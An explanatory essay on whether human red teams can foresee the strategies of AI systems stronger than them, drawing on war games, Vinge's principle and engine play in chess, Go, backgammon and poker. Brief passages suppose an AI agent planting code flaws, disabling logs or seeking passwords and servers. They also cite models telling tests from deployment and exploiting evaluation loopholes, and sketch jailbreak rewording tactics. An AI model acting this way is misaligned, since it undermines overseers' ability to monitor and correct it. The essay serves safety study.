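# Can human red teams anticipate the strategies of AI systems that outplay them?

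## What is being asked of a red team that faces a stronger system?

A red team is a group of people, or a program, assigned to act as the adversary and find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the basic argument for the practice in a 1987 essay on war games and the control of nuclear forces. He wrote that a person cannot draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him", no matter how rigorous his analysis or heroic his imagination. Someone else has to think of them. Armed forces have long used red teams, and AI companies now use them to test models before release.

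Schelling's argument assumes that the missing idea would occur to some other person. An AI system that outplays every human may use strategies that no human would think of, and it is unclear how much a human red team can do against it.

### Why planners play games

Schelling called his remark an impossibility theorem, and it is close to a point of logic. People cannot list the things that would never occur to them, because they would have to think of each item to write it down. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the remark with the passage before it, in which Schelling describes other merits of games. Games motivate people, who learn the streets of Berlin faster by playing than by poring over a map. Players can try out policies they are not yet ready to propose seriously, and an official playing a Russian leader can mock Washington's policies at little risk. Schelling then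 set these merits aside because patient analysis could in principle achieve the same results. But analysis cannot confront planners with a move they would not have thought of themselves.

Let P be the set of moves that would occur to the planner, R the set that would occur to the red team, and A the set that the adversary might use. The red team is useful for finding moves that are in both R and A but not in P. Nobody on the defending side can list or count the moves in A that lie outside both P and R. This is a simplification, because a surprising move makes both sides think and may give them ideas that neither had at the start. Red teaming can fail if the red team thinks so much like the planner that R adds almost nothing to P, or if A extends well beyond both.

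American officials ran into the problem of like-minded teams in the early 1960s. A participant in the crisis games of those years described them in an interview held by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster. A blue team played the West, a red team played the Soviet side, and a control team ran the game. A typical scenario began with an uprising in East Germany that cut off the American, British and French garrisons in Berlin. The organisers of the first game expected nuclear escalation so quickly that they planned to study events at the headquarters of the US bomber force. Over many games, almost nothing happened there. The control team fed both sides false reports to provoke them, but this rarely worked.

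According to the participant, senior officials would not do, even in a game, what they would have thought reckless in life, and they assumed the Soviets were just as cautious. Players found it easier to imagine the red side sending East German troops against the Americans than sending Soviet ones, because of the strong tradition that American and Soviet soldiers must never shoot at each other. The participant hoped the games showed that real escalation is hard to start, but the games are better evidence about the Americans who played them. The players may well have been right about Soviet caution, since Soviet officials also had cities to lose. But testers have much less reason to assume that an AI system shares their inhibitions.

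A planner can also think of a move and then dismiss it. Schelling described this in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the Pearl Harbor attack (quoted at length in SKMurphy, 2018). The US government of 1941 was expecting trouble, he wrote, but was busy thinking through the "obvious" Japanese moves. He blamed a tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." He argued that a contingency planners have not studied looks strange to them, so they judge it unlikely and never study it. SKMurphy adds the later case of Tom Clancy's novel *Debt of Honor*, which was published seven years before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and ends with an airliner crashing into the US Capitol.

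In both cases, people had thought of the move. Japanese officers planned Pearl Harbor, and an American red team with enough freedom might have proposed it. These failures therefore support using red teams and people from outside the planner's circle. They don't show what happens when no person would think of the adversary's best moves.

### Attacking a model and anticipating one

Red teams usually work from a threat model, a written account of who or what might cause harm, how, and which defences stand in the way. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists threat modelling among the report's risk management practices, along with capability tests and incident reporting.

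For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the safety report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A threat model for this case might name the novice as the adversary, the model's advice as the route, and the model's trained refusals and the company's monitoring of accounts as the defences. A red team would then play the novice. Its members might reword a forbidden question, wrap it in a story or split it into innocent-looking parts, and keep going until the model answers or they run out of ideas.

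In that exercise, people attack a model to see whether it breaks, and the adversary is a human much like the testers. The term red teaming also covers working out what a capable model might itself do. Suppose a company lets an AI agent write and run code on its servers. The red team asks what the agent could do if it pursued an aim the company never intended, and whether the company's defences would catch it. The agent might plant a flaw in the code for later use or switch off a log. Because the adversary here is the model, the testers have to plan as it would, even though it may be better at the work than they are.

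Most tests of human red teams measure how well people attack models, which is only indirect evidence of how well they would do at the harder task of anticipating a model's strategies. The skills overlap, since people who think of what the designers overlooked will do better at both. But an attacker gets feedback after every attempt, and can send a thousand prompts, see which one works and build on it without having predicted anything. Someone trying to anticipate a model that does not yet exist gets no such feedback. Finding a hole in a model's defences is also weak evidence that a tester could name the plan a stronger model would form. Failed attacks are just as hard to interpret, because a model may resist them thanks to well-trained refusals and still be capable of plans that its testers would never list.

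Watching the model in tests does not fully make up for this. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The behaviour a red team sees in tests may therefore differ from the behaviour it needs to predict.

### Foreseeing, recognising and explaining

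Games offer a long record of people facing stronger machines. Programs have surpassed every human player at chess, Go, backgammon and poker, and anyone can study the moves. When using this record, it helps to distinguish three abilities that "anticipate" can refer to. Foreseeing a strategy means naming it before the stronger system has used it. Recognising a strategy means seeing that it is strong or dangerous when it is used, before the outcome shows it. Explaining a strategy means giving reasons that let a person choose well in new positions.

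A famous chess ending shows the difference. White has a king on c2 and a pawn on c7, one step from the far edge of the board, where a pawn becomes a stronger piece of the player's choice. Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d4. It is White's move, and almost everyone would make a queen, the most powerful piece. Black then checks with the rook on c4, and White must capture it or lose the queen. The capture leaves Black with no legal move but not in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate. White wins by making a rook instead.

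A player foresees the winning move by naming it before White plays it. A player who considered only promoting to a queen may still recognise the new rook's strength as soon as it appears on the board. To explain the move, a player must also know why it works. A queen on c4 attacks a2, the last free square of Black's king, and a rook on c4 does not, so the stalemate trick fails. The new rook also threatens checkmate down the edge of the board. Black's best defence is to block with a rook on a4, but White's king then steps to b3, attacking that rook and preparing mate on c1. A player who understands these reasons will make a queen in the next ending, where there is no risk of stalemate, while one who only memorised the answer may make another rook.

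Experts too can miss a move that a beginner can follow once somebody has shown it. In 1895 a Glasgow newspaper columnist presented this ending as a draw, until a priest, Fernando Saavedra, pointed out that promoting the pawn to a rook wins.

Which defences can work for a company that deploys AI systems depends on whether its red team can foresee, recognise or explain a danger. If the red team foresees a route to harm, engineers can close it before release. If people can only recognise the danger as it unfolds, the company needs monitoring and enough time to intervene. An explanation helps with the next case, which will differ somewhat from the last. Vinge's principle is the claim that in a complicated domain a weaker mind cannot predict the exact actions of a stronger one. This claim is only about foreseeing, so the weaker mind may still be able to recognise or explain those actions afterwards.

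### How a superhuman engine chooses its moves

A superhuman engine is a game program that reliably beats the best human players. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine that runs on ordinary processors, combines search with a learned evaluation.

Search means trying out moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. With about thirty legal moves in a position, looking only four moves ahead (two by each side) gives about 810,000 lines of play. Engines reduce this number by dropping a move as soon as they find one reply that makes it worse than an alternative they have already examined. Checking more replies could not make the move better, so the engine uses the time to search other moves more deeply.

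A chess engine usually has to stop searching long before checkmate and estimate which side is ahead. Programmers used to write the rules for this estimate by hand, assigning points for things like a knight or a safe king. Stockfish dropped the last of its handwritten evaluation in July 2023 and now relies on a neural network, a mathematical function with many values that are adjusted by training on examples. When the Stockfish team announced version 19 in September 2026, it described a training set of hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero.

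Leela learned by self-play, meaning that it improved by playing against versions of itself. The method became famous in 2017 with AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with the rules of chess and no human games. At first, the outputs of AlphaZero's network were random. After each batch of games, training shifted the network's estimates towards the results and its preferred moves towards the ones the search had favoured. The improved network guided a better search, which produced better games to learn from. After four hours on a large bank of specialised chips, AlphaZero reached the level of the Stockfish of the day. It then played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none.

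A chess engine can acquire a strategy that nobody involved in developing it understands. Stockfish's developers test each change to its play over tens of thousands of games against an older version, and they keep the change if the results are good enough. The finished engine gives a player a move, a numerical score and the predicted line of play, but people have to work out the reasons themselves.

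### How large the gap is

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number from which one can compute the expected score between two players. A win counts one point and a draw half a point. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb - Ra)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 200 points below the opponent has an expected score of about 0.24. For a player 800 points below, the exponent is 800/400 = 2, so E = 1/(1 + 10²), or about 0.0099. That is about one point in 100 games, which could be a single win or two draws.

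The actual gap is probably roughly this size. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen as the top human player in December 2026, with a rating of 2804. Stockfish was rated about 3650 in November on the main list of CCRL, a group of volunteers who play engines against one another. Taken at face value, the difference of 846 points would give Carlsen one point in about 131 games.

The Elo gap between top humans and top engines should not be taken at face value, because a rating describes results within one pool of players and the two groups hardly ever meet. Even among engines, ratings vary with the pool. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one chess variant and 3829 in another. Compared with Carlsen's rating, the first figure implies that he would score one point in about 1,670 games, and the second implies one in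 about 366. The formula is also least reliable for large rating gaps, since weaker players tend to do somewhat better than Elo's original model predicts.

Direct tests are few, small and old. In August 2014 Nakamura, then rated 2798 and fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5, which played without its opening library and endgame tables. Nakamura had help from an older engine in two of the games, and Stockfish started a pawn down in the other two. Stockfish won each pair by 1.5 to 0.5. Stockfish has improved since then, and its developers measured a gain of up to 44 rating points for version 19 alone over the previous version.

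## Can you predict a player who is better than you, even in principle?

According to Vinge's principle, a person who would score one point in a hundred games against Stockfish cannot reliably predict its moves, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as it does. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, reprints Vinge's account of how the editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a brilliant character escapes from prison, but has to think of a brilliant escape to describe one.

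### The Deep Blue argument

The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. The argument in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose you can name, in every position and without a machine's help, the exact move Deep Blue would play.
2. Then you can sit down at a board and play those moves yourself.
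3. Your results would be as good as Deep Blue's.
4. But Deep Blue is stronger than you, so your results would be worse, and the supposition must be false.

This argument rules out only perfect prediction. You might still predict nine out of ten of Deep Blue's moves and lose because of the tenth. To predict every move, you would have to be as strong as Deep Blue, and even that would not be enough, since equally strong players often surprise each other.

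The argument applies only in a rich domain, one too large and irregular for us to search all the good strategies or to rule events out with confidence. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because a game lasts at most nine moves and a child can learn never to lose, so no program can do better than draw against that child. Chess is far too large to search. With thirty legal moves per turn, a game of forty moves by each side could follow about 10^118 different lines. It is also irregular, because shifting one pawn by one square can turn a win into a draw. The rules still allow some firm predictions. A bishop that starts on a light square will never capture anything on a dark one, however strong the player. People also already know the best move in some positions. Anyone who has learned Saavedra's ending can predict Stockfish's first move there, because only one move wins.

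The argument also rules out help from a machine. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that people could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its computations on paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person who checked one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The commenter suspects that Deep Blue is therefore only faster than us, and not really better at chess. The distinction makes little difference to someone who has to reply before the clock runs out. The principle also holds if you use a machine, because a person with a copy of Deep Blue can predict its moves but can also play as well as it does.

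The remaining premise is that the prediction must name exact moves, and a red team may not need that much.

### Surer of the result, less sure of the move

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would often succeed. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. The more skilled we think a program is, the more confident we become of the final result and the less confident we become of its next move.

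In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You cannot predict a single turn, but you are confident that you will arrive. To be confident of that, you need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the city. Yudkowsky also imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. A weak observer would guess the same move for either player in any position, so believing that Kasparov is better changes only the observer's prediction of who wins.

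A player can also be hard to predict and still play badly. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. Arbital describes a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You are exactly as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as of Deep Blue's, but you should expect RandomBlue to get much worse results.

Suppose your lists always give a total of 2 percent probability to moves that look like losing blunders, because Deep Blue may see something you have missed. Deep Blue will play such a move only if its search rates it best, while RandomBlue will play one whenever it is randomly drawn. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has a 1 - 0.98^40 chance, or about 55 percent, of playing at least one of them, and most really will be blunders. So a surprising move should make you more worried about losing if it comes from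 Deep Blue, but less worried if it comes from RandomBlue.

Weak players are hard to predict too, because they make more mistakes than experts and mistakes are hard to predict. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3, a network trained to predict the moves of human players on the chess site Lichess. In a test covering a wide range of skill, it predicted 57.1 percent of moves correctly. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports that Maia-3 predicted 60.1 percent of the moves of Lichess players rated above 3000, and 66.1 percent when combined with Stockfish's search. The two tests used different games, but they give no sign that experts are less predictable than everyone else. The Vingean claim, however, is about a weaker mind that has to guess without tools like Maia-3 and Stockfish.

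When a chess engine makes an odd-looking move, Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* recommends that an ordinary player assume the move is better than it looks, or that the move the player expected was worse. According to the page, this rule is for ordinary players, and some engine moves that look like mistakes are mistakes.

In *Vingean Agency*, Abram Demski uses the same attitude to model a stronger agent. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. He cannot predict what she will do, but he expects her to achieve her goals at least as well as she would with the best plan he can find for her. Similarly, if a red team finds a plan that would work, it should assume that a stronger agent with the same goal could do at least as much damage. This gives the team a minimum for the damage but no maximum. Even the minimum is doubtful if the agent is stronger overall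 but worse than the testers at one step of the plan. Demski describes a spectrum of such cases, in which each side knows things the other does not.

### Moves, plans and outcomes

Consider a predictor who names each of an engine's moves correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance of naming all 40 moves in a game is

0.6^40 ≈ 1.3 × 10^-9

or roughly one game in 750 million. On average the predictor gets one and a half moves right before the first miss. To have an even chance of naming all 40, the predictor would have to be right about 98.3 percent of the time on each move. Yet if the engine's opponent is 800 Elo points weaker, anyone who simply bets on the engine will be right in at least 98 games out of 100.

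In real games, some moves are easier to guess than others. The reply to a capture is often obvious, while a quiet move in the middle of the game may be very hard to predict. Suppose the predictor is certain of 20 moves and has a 0.2 chance of guessing each of the other 20. The average chance per move is still 0.6, but the chance of naming all 40 drops to about one in 100 trillion.

These figures understate the predictor's ability, because many moves are interchangeable. If two moves are equally good in each of ten positions in a game, and the engine picks between them at random, even a perfect player would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of predicting all ten choices.

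Someone can mispredict a chess player's move and still predict the result correctly. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Stockfish's evaluations and counted how often each network chose Stockfish's top move. Where Stockfish rated several moves equal, they arbitrarily picked one as the right answer, so a network could choose an equally good move and be marked wrong. In a game against a human, one of their networks could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and it played the slower line. A spectator who expected the faster checkmate would have been wrong about the move but still right that the network would win.

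A player's plan is more specific than the final result but less specific than the exact moves. Suppose an engine reaches an endgame with an extra pawn. A club player can predict that it will trade off the remaining pieces, advance the pawn and promote it. The club player doesn't know where the engine's king will stand ten moves later and will probably lose anyway, because knowing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. The Deep Blue argument therefore doesn't rule out predicting plans. Step 3 depends on copying the engine's moves exactly, and someone who copies only its plan gains only part of its strength.

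Red teams mostly need to predict plans. Suppose a red team expects the AI agent that writes and runs code on a company's servers to try to switch off a log. Dozens of commands might do this, but the red team doesn't need to guess which one the agent will use. The forecast is useful because engineers can protect the record against all of them by sending a copy of each log entry to a machine the agent cannot reach. The forecast fails if the agent has a kind of plan that is not on the red team's list.

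### Plans that are not on anyone's list

Yudkowsky calls this problem cognitive uncontainability. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. In terms of the sets from Schelling's argument, part of A lies outside both P and R, no matter how many people join the red team.

Superior intelligence is the usual reason a system's strategies are hard to predict, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives another. A program that is worse than people overall may search a part of the domain that people find hard to think about. Many stories of programs doing something bizarre fit this description. A surprising strategy is therefore weak evidence that a system is stronger than its testers, and testers need to stay alert even while they are still better at most things.

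In the strong form, the agent uses facts that we lack. The LessWrong page *Strong Uncontainability* gives the example of a person in the 10th century trying to predict how someone in the 20th would cool a house. The medieval person might suggest building in a cooler place or running a stream through the living room, but would not suggest an air conditioner, which compresses a gas so that it heats up, lets that heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand and cool. Even with the complete blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to work until they learned how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a motor.

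The ordinary form stops a red team from foreseeing a strategy. The strong form also stops it from recognising one, so its members could read the plan in full and dismiss it. It may still be possible to explain the plan to them, since a medieval engineer could presumably learn some physics. The LessWrong page leaves open whether a superintelligence might have strategies that nobody could explain to us, as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. The physicist David Wolpert takes up this harder question in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), which stresses how limited human language is, although it is perhaps our most important tool for extending our thinking.

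The argument that strong uncontainability is likely is partly historical. People of the 10th century could not have contained people of the 20th, though both had the same kind of brain, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. Some fields also seem to have many undiscovered strategies. The page's main example is human psychology, where people have often found surprising ways to manipulate one another.

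But we know some fields very well, so chemists can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. The page adds a weaker argument from the apparent absence of aliens. If faster-than-light travel were possible, some older civilisation would probably have used it to reach us by now.

Given these arguments, I doubt there is a general answer. The danger depends on how well people understand the particular domain.

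### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tries to turn the Deep Blue argument into a general impossibility result. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when we know its ultimate goals. He supposes, for contradiction, that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

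The proof has the same limits as the chess version, and it omits the first premise. A person can predict that a superintelligence won't lose at tic-tac-toe, and can often predict where it will play. The contradiction appears only in domains where greater intelligence leads to better decisions. Even there, the proof shows that some predictions must fail, but not how many. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can beat chance. He suggests, as a rough guide, that the amount of surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system.

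Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies to stupid programs as well as clever ones, and it doesn't stop engineers from proving something about a particular program.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, but this goes well beyond what the proof supports. A chess server's programmers can guarantee that no engine will ever complete an illegal move, because the server can reject every one, and they can do this without knowing which legal moves the engine will choose. It is much harder to say whether anyone can find such guarantees for a powerful AI system.

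### What remains predictable

Much of Yampolskiy's paper presents other people's arguments that we can predict something about a superior mind. Several of these arguments start from the mind's goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people may influence the values of future superintelligences, and that those values will largely determine what the world looks like. He also expects economic rationality to make some behaviour of competing agents predictable. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argue that inspecting an agent's design may reveal the consequences of running it, even if nobody can predict its exact actions.

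These forecasts are only as good as our knowledge of the goals. The passenger knows that the driver is going to the airport, and the rules of chess define winning, but a red team may have to guess an AI agent's goals.

Red teams can get around part of this difficulty by predicting which resources an agent will want. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. If it contains superconducting cables, we can guess that they carry electricity efficiently, because efficient power is useful for many purposes. By the same reasoning, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals will often want energy, money or computing power. A red team that can't identify an agent's goal can still ask how the agent might get hold of passwords or extra servers. This narrows down the likely targets, though it may not help much in predicting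 how the agent would reach them.

Better tools can also help. In experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, small networks predicted Stockfish's top move about 63 percent of the time without searching ahead. The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess. This fits the Deep Blue argument that a good enough predictor of a strong player becomes a strong player. But the network's remaining errors still weakened its play. In the researchers' own tournament, it was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data, which by the Elo formula means an expected score of about 0.085 per game. It was also trained on about 15 billion Stockfish evaluations, and nobody can collect such data from a system that does not exist yet.

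Another approach is to look inside the system. Researchers have found evidence that Leela's network represents its own best moves several turns ahead. But a person who could read the network's middle layers perfectly would still sometimes predict the wrong move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that in puzzles with a single winning move, the middle layers often find that move, and the final layer then overrides it in favour of a safer one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studied this kind of override, notes that Leela normally combines the network with a search, so the engine doesn't always play the move the network prefers.

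Finally, some limits apply to every player. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some futures even if we can't say which of the rest will happen. AI Impacts, a research group, considers chaos, in which tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin a forecast. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, extending it by ten days would require measurements about 1,000 times more precise. More intelligence would not remove that requirement, so an AI system's advantage over people may be small in tasks that depend on such forecasts.

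Narrowness can also limit how unpredictable a system is. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that a top chess program may make moves nobody could predict, but it will generally only play chess.

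## Which engine strategies did experts fail to foresee, and which did they already know?

Experts in backgammon, Go, poker and chess already knew most of what the strongest programs play. In most of the well-documented cases where they missed a strategy, they knew the move but had judged it to be bad.

### Backgammon: where to risk a checker

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race fifteen checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. Two or more checkers on a point are safe and block the opponent. An opponent who lands on a lone checker sends it back to the start.

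*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. At the time, nearly all experts used the 1 in the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 to move a single checker from their 6 point to their empty 5 point, a play called slotting. If the opponent misses the checker, its owner can cover it with another next turn and hold a valuable blocking point. But the opponent hits it with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, and a hit checker loses 20 steps of progress.

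TD-Gammon used the 1 to separate the two checkers at the far end of the track, a move players call splitting. The checker that moved loses only two steps if the opponent hits it. The separated checkers also have more ways to form a safe point in the opponent's territory.

In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published an analysis that found splitting better than slotting. It was based on rollouts, in which a program plays out each option thousands of times with new dice rolls. A few top players tried splitting and did well, and by 1995 slotting, the standard choice for 30 years, had almost disappeared from tournaments. The rollouts alone were open to doubt, because the program that favoured splitting also played out the games. The tournament successes were a more independent check, although Tesauro doesn't say how many there were.

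Experts must have known about the split, since there are only a few ways to play a 1 at the start of the game, but they ranked it too low. The same is true of a harder case from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four steps. He used two of them to hit a checker and make a point, and the other two to build a block on his 7 point. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose the same first two moves but used the other two to advance two rear checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. By the accepted rankings this was wrong on two counts, because experts thought the 21 point better for defence and the 7 point better for blocking. In TD-Gammon's rollouts, its play was better by nearly a tenth of a point per game.

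TD-Gammon surprised experts with these plays before it was stronger than the best humans. Its first version lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991, and a later version lost a 40-game session to Robertie by a single point.

Much of TD-Gammon's play was already familiar to experts. In its first few thousand training games, the network learned basics that beginners also learn: hitting exposed checkers, avoiding leaving its own exposed and building new points. With only the raw board position as input, it reached a strong intermediate level. The versions that challenged champions also received measurements that Tesauro had designed earlier to capture expert concepts. Kit Woolsey, one of the game's leading analysts, thought the program judged complex positions much better than he did, but that he was still better in some technical positions where a person could calculate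 the answer.

### Go: the corner invasion that came too early

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Corners take the fewest stones to enclose because the edges of the board already close off two sides. A common way to claim a corner is to place a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from each edge. The opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, closer to the corner, and take the corner. In return, the defender gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board, which helps in later fights and can become the border of a large territory.

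Lin (2017) writes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that other players would have ridiculed an early invasion of a corner with only the 4-4 stone in it. Teachers held that on a nearly empty board, the defender's wall was worth much more than the invader's corner. Players did use the invasion later in the game, when the defender had stones on both sides and there was no good approach from outside.

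AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played the early invasion in online games under the name Master. It left out the last two exchanges of the textbook sequence, in which the invader secures the corner and the defender strengthens the wall. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains that this makes the corner slightly less secure, but the invader still has two ways to rescue the stones and can use one if the opponent blocks the other.

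Leaving the sequence unfinished also leaves a weakness in the wall. The Go strategy blog Resigning in Sente (2021) points out that the invader can use the saved turn to place a stone that limits the wall's influence, and exploit the weakness later. Lin calls the two exchanges a blind spot because everyone who had learned the sequence played them automatically. Experts had judged the invasion by a version that included these two unnecessary concessions.

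Even AlphaGo's own earlier games were a poor guide to how often a later version would play early 3-3 invasions. Michael Redmond, a professional player quoted by the American Go Association, counted them in just two of the 60 Master games, but found about 40 in 50 games that a later version played against itself. A red team that had studied the Master games might have listed the invasion as rare.

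Human players also added to the idea. According to Lin, the professional Li Zhe argued that the invasion's real purpose was to take away the 4-4 stone's base, leaving the defender's group open to attack. Li then invaded on the seventh move of an official game.

Baker and Fan describe two more surprises. Go players have a saying that stones on the second line from the edge bring only defeat, yet in one game AlphaGo placed six in a row there. The stones enclosed only four points of territory, but they kept the opponent's groups apart, and AlphaGo then reduced the influence it had conceded. In a complicated corner sequence called the Magic Sword, AlphaGo often gave the opponent a strong wall in exchange for territory, a variation most players would not have considered.

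The value of a wall depends on the stones around it, so no new rule about corners and walls covers all of these games. The examples above might suggest that human players overrated walls, but Baker and Fan also show a game in which AlphaGo let its opponent take three corners while its own stones influenced the whole board.

AlphaGo is a weaker test than AlphaZero of how much the experts already knew, because its developers first trained it on human games. Baker and Fan note that it usually followed the standard corner sequences of the day, but some of its agreement with professionals came from that training.

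### Poker: one rule confirmed and one rejected

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and shared cards appear in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. Before the first round, two players must place bets called the small blind and the big blind. Matching the big blind without raising is called limping. Professionals generally advise against it because a raise might win the pot at once, while a limp lets opponents see more cards cheaply.

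Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, learned by self-play without human data. Brown et al. (2019) report that it limped (called the big blind instead of raising) early in training but gradually stopped, except when it was in the small blind and had already put in half that amount. Self-play therefore reproduced the standard advice of human experts, including the exception for the small blind.

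Pluribus did not reproduce the advice against "donk betting", and made donk bets far more often than professionals do. A donk bet is when a player ends one round by calling an opponent's bet and then opens the next round with a bet. Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers developed Pluribus with Facebook, says players see this as a weak move. The usual objection is that the opponent, who has just been betting, will probably bet again. A player who checks (passes without betting) gives the opponent a chance to bluff and can still raise afterwards.

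*Let's Read Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains when such a bet makes sense. Sometimes a new shared card helps the caller's likely hands much more than the opponent's. The opponent may then stop betting even with a strong hand, so the caller gains nothing by waiting for another bluff. The commentator presents this as ordinary poker reasoning, so at least some players could explain the exceptions. The professionals' mistake may have been applying a good rule of thumb nearly everywhere.

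It is unclear how much donk betting contributed to Pluribus's success. The program won an average of 48 big blinds per thousand hands, with a standard error of 25, over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. But that result reflects its whole strategy, and no comparison isolates the donk bets. Part of its edge came from doing a familiar thing better than most players. Darren Elias, one of the professionals who played it, told the university that its major strength was mixing its actions unpredictably (quoted by Smithsonian Magazine). He said human players try to do the same, but most can't do it in a perfectly random and consistent way.

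### Chess: rook's pawns and long investments

AlphaZero is a better test of independent discovery than AlphaGo because it learned chess without any human games. For *Game Changer* (2019), grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied its games with DeepMind's help, including many that DeepMind had not published. They write that much of its play matches the wisdom players have built up over 200 years, but they also found strategies that went further than human practice or broke well-established rules of good play.

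One of these strategies was to advance the rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board. Beginners learn not to move these pawns early, because they need to bring out their pieces and may need the pawns to shelter the king. AlphaZero often pushed one up the board until it stood next to the enemy king. A pawn there takes away an escape square and can protect a queen that moves in to give checkmate. The defender can seldom remove it and has to watch for threats of checkmate for a long time.

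The other strategy was the long-term sacrifice. Players count material by giving each piece a value, such as one for a pawn, three for a knight and nine for a queen. These values summarise what a piece can usually do, so a knight stuck at the edge may be worth much less than three. According to DeepMind (2018), AlphaZero seemed to value material less than human players do, and gave up pieces or pawns for advantages that helped it only much later.

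Sadler's notes record how well a strong grandmaster could guess AlphaZero's plans. In one game against Stockfish, AlphaZero had a pawn deep in enemy territory that Sadler considered one of its greatest assets. He expected AlphaZero to exchange a bishop for a knight and then invade on the weakened squares. Instead, it let Stockfish's knight go to the edge of the board to take the pawn, while it advanced its other pawns and shut in Stockfish's king. Over the next 25 moves or so, AlphaZero exchanged off Stockfish's remaining active pieces, leaving Stockfish with a useless knight, a rook tied to the back row and no way to stop one of AlphaZero's pawns. Sadler writes that the strategy "took me completely by surprise", though he thinks his own plan was probably not bad either.

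In another game, AlphaZero sacrificed two pawns on the side of the board where Stockfish's king stood. Sadler expected it to line up its pieces on one of the columns this had opened. Instead, AlphaZero forced open the centre to give its bishops a clear path towards the king. Sadler had correctly guessed the target of the attack but not the route. Sadler and Regan chose these games because they were instructive, so we can't use them to estimate how often he guessed right. But the games do show that AlphaZero could still surprise him after he had some experience of its play.

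Sadler and Regan suggest one reason for the difference in style. Stockfish evaluates a position by the best line it can find for both sides, whereas AlphaZero averages its estimates over all the lines it examines, giving more weight to those it examines most. AlphaZero can therefore head for a position where many continuations look promising before it has found a winning line. They compare this to a human player who goes for a position because it feels good.

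### Ideas that past masters already had

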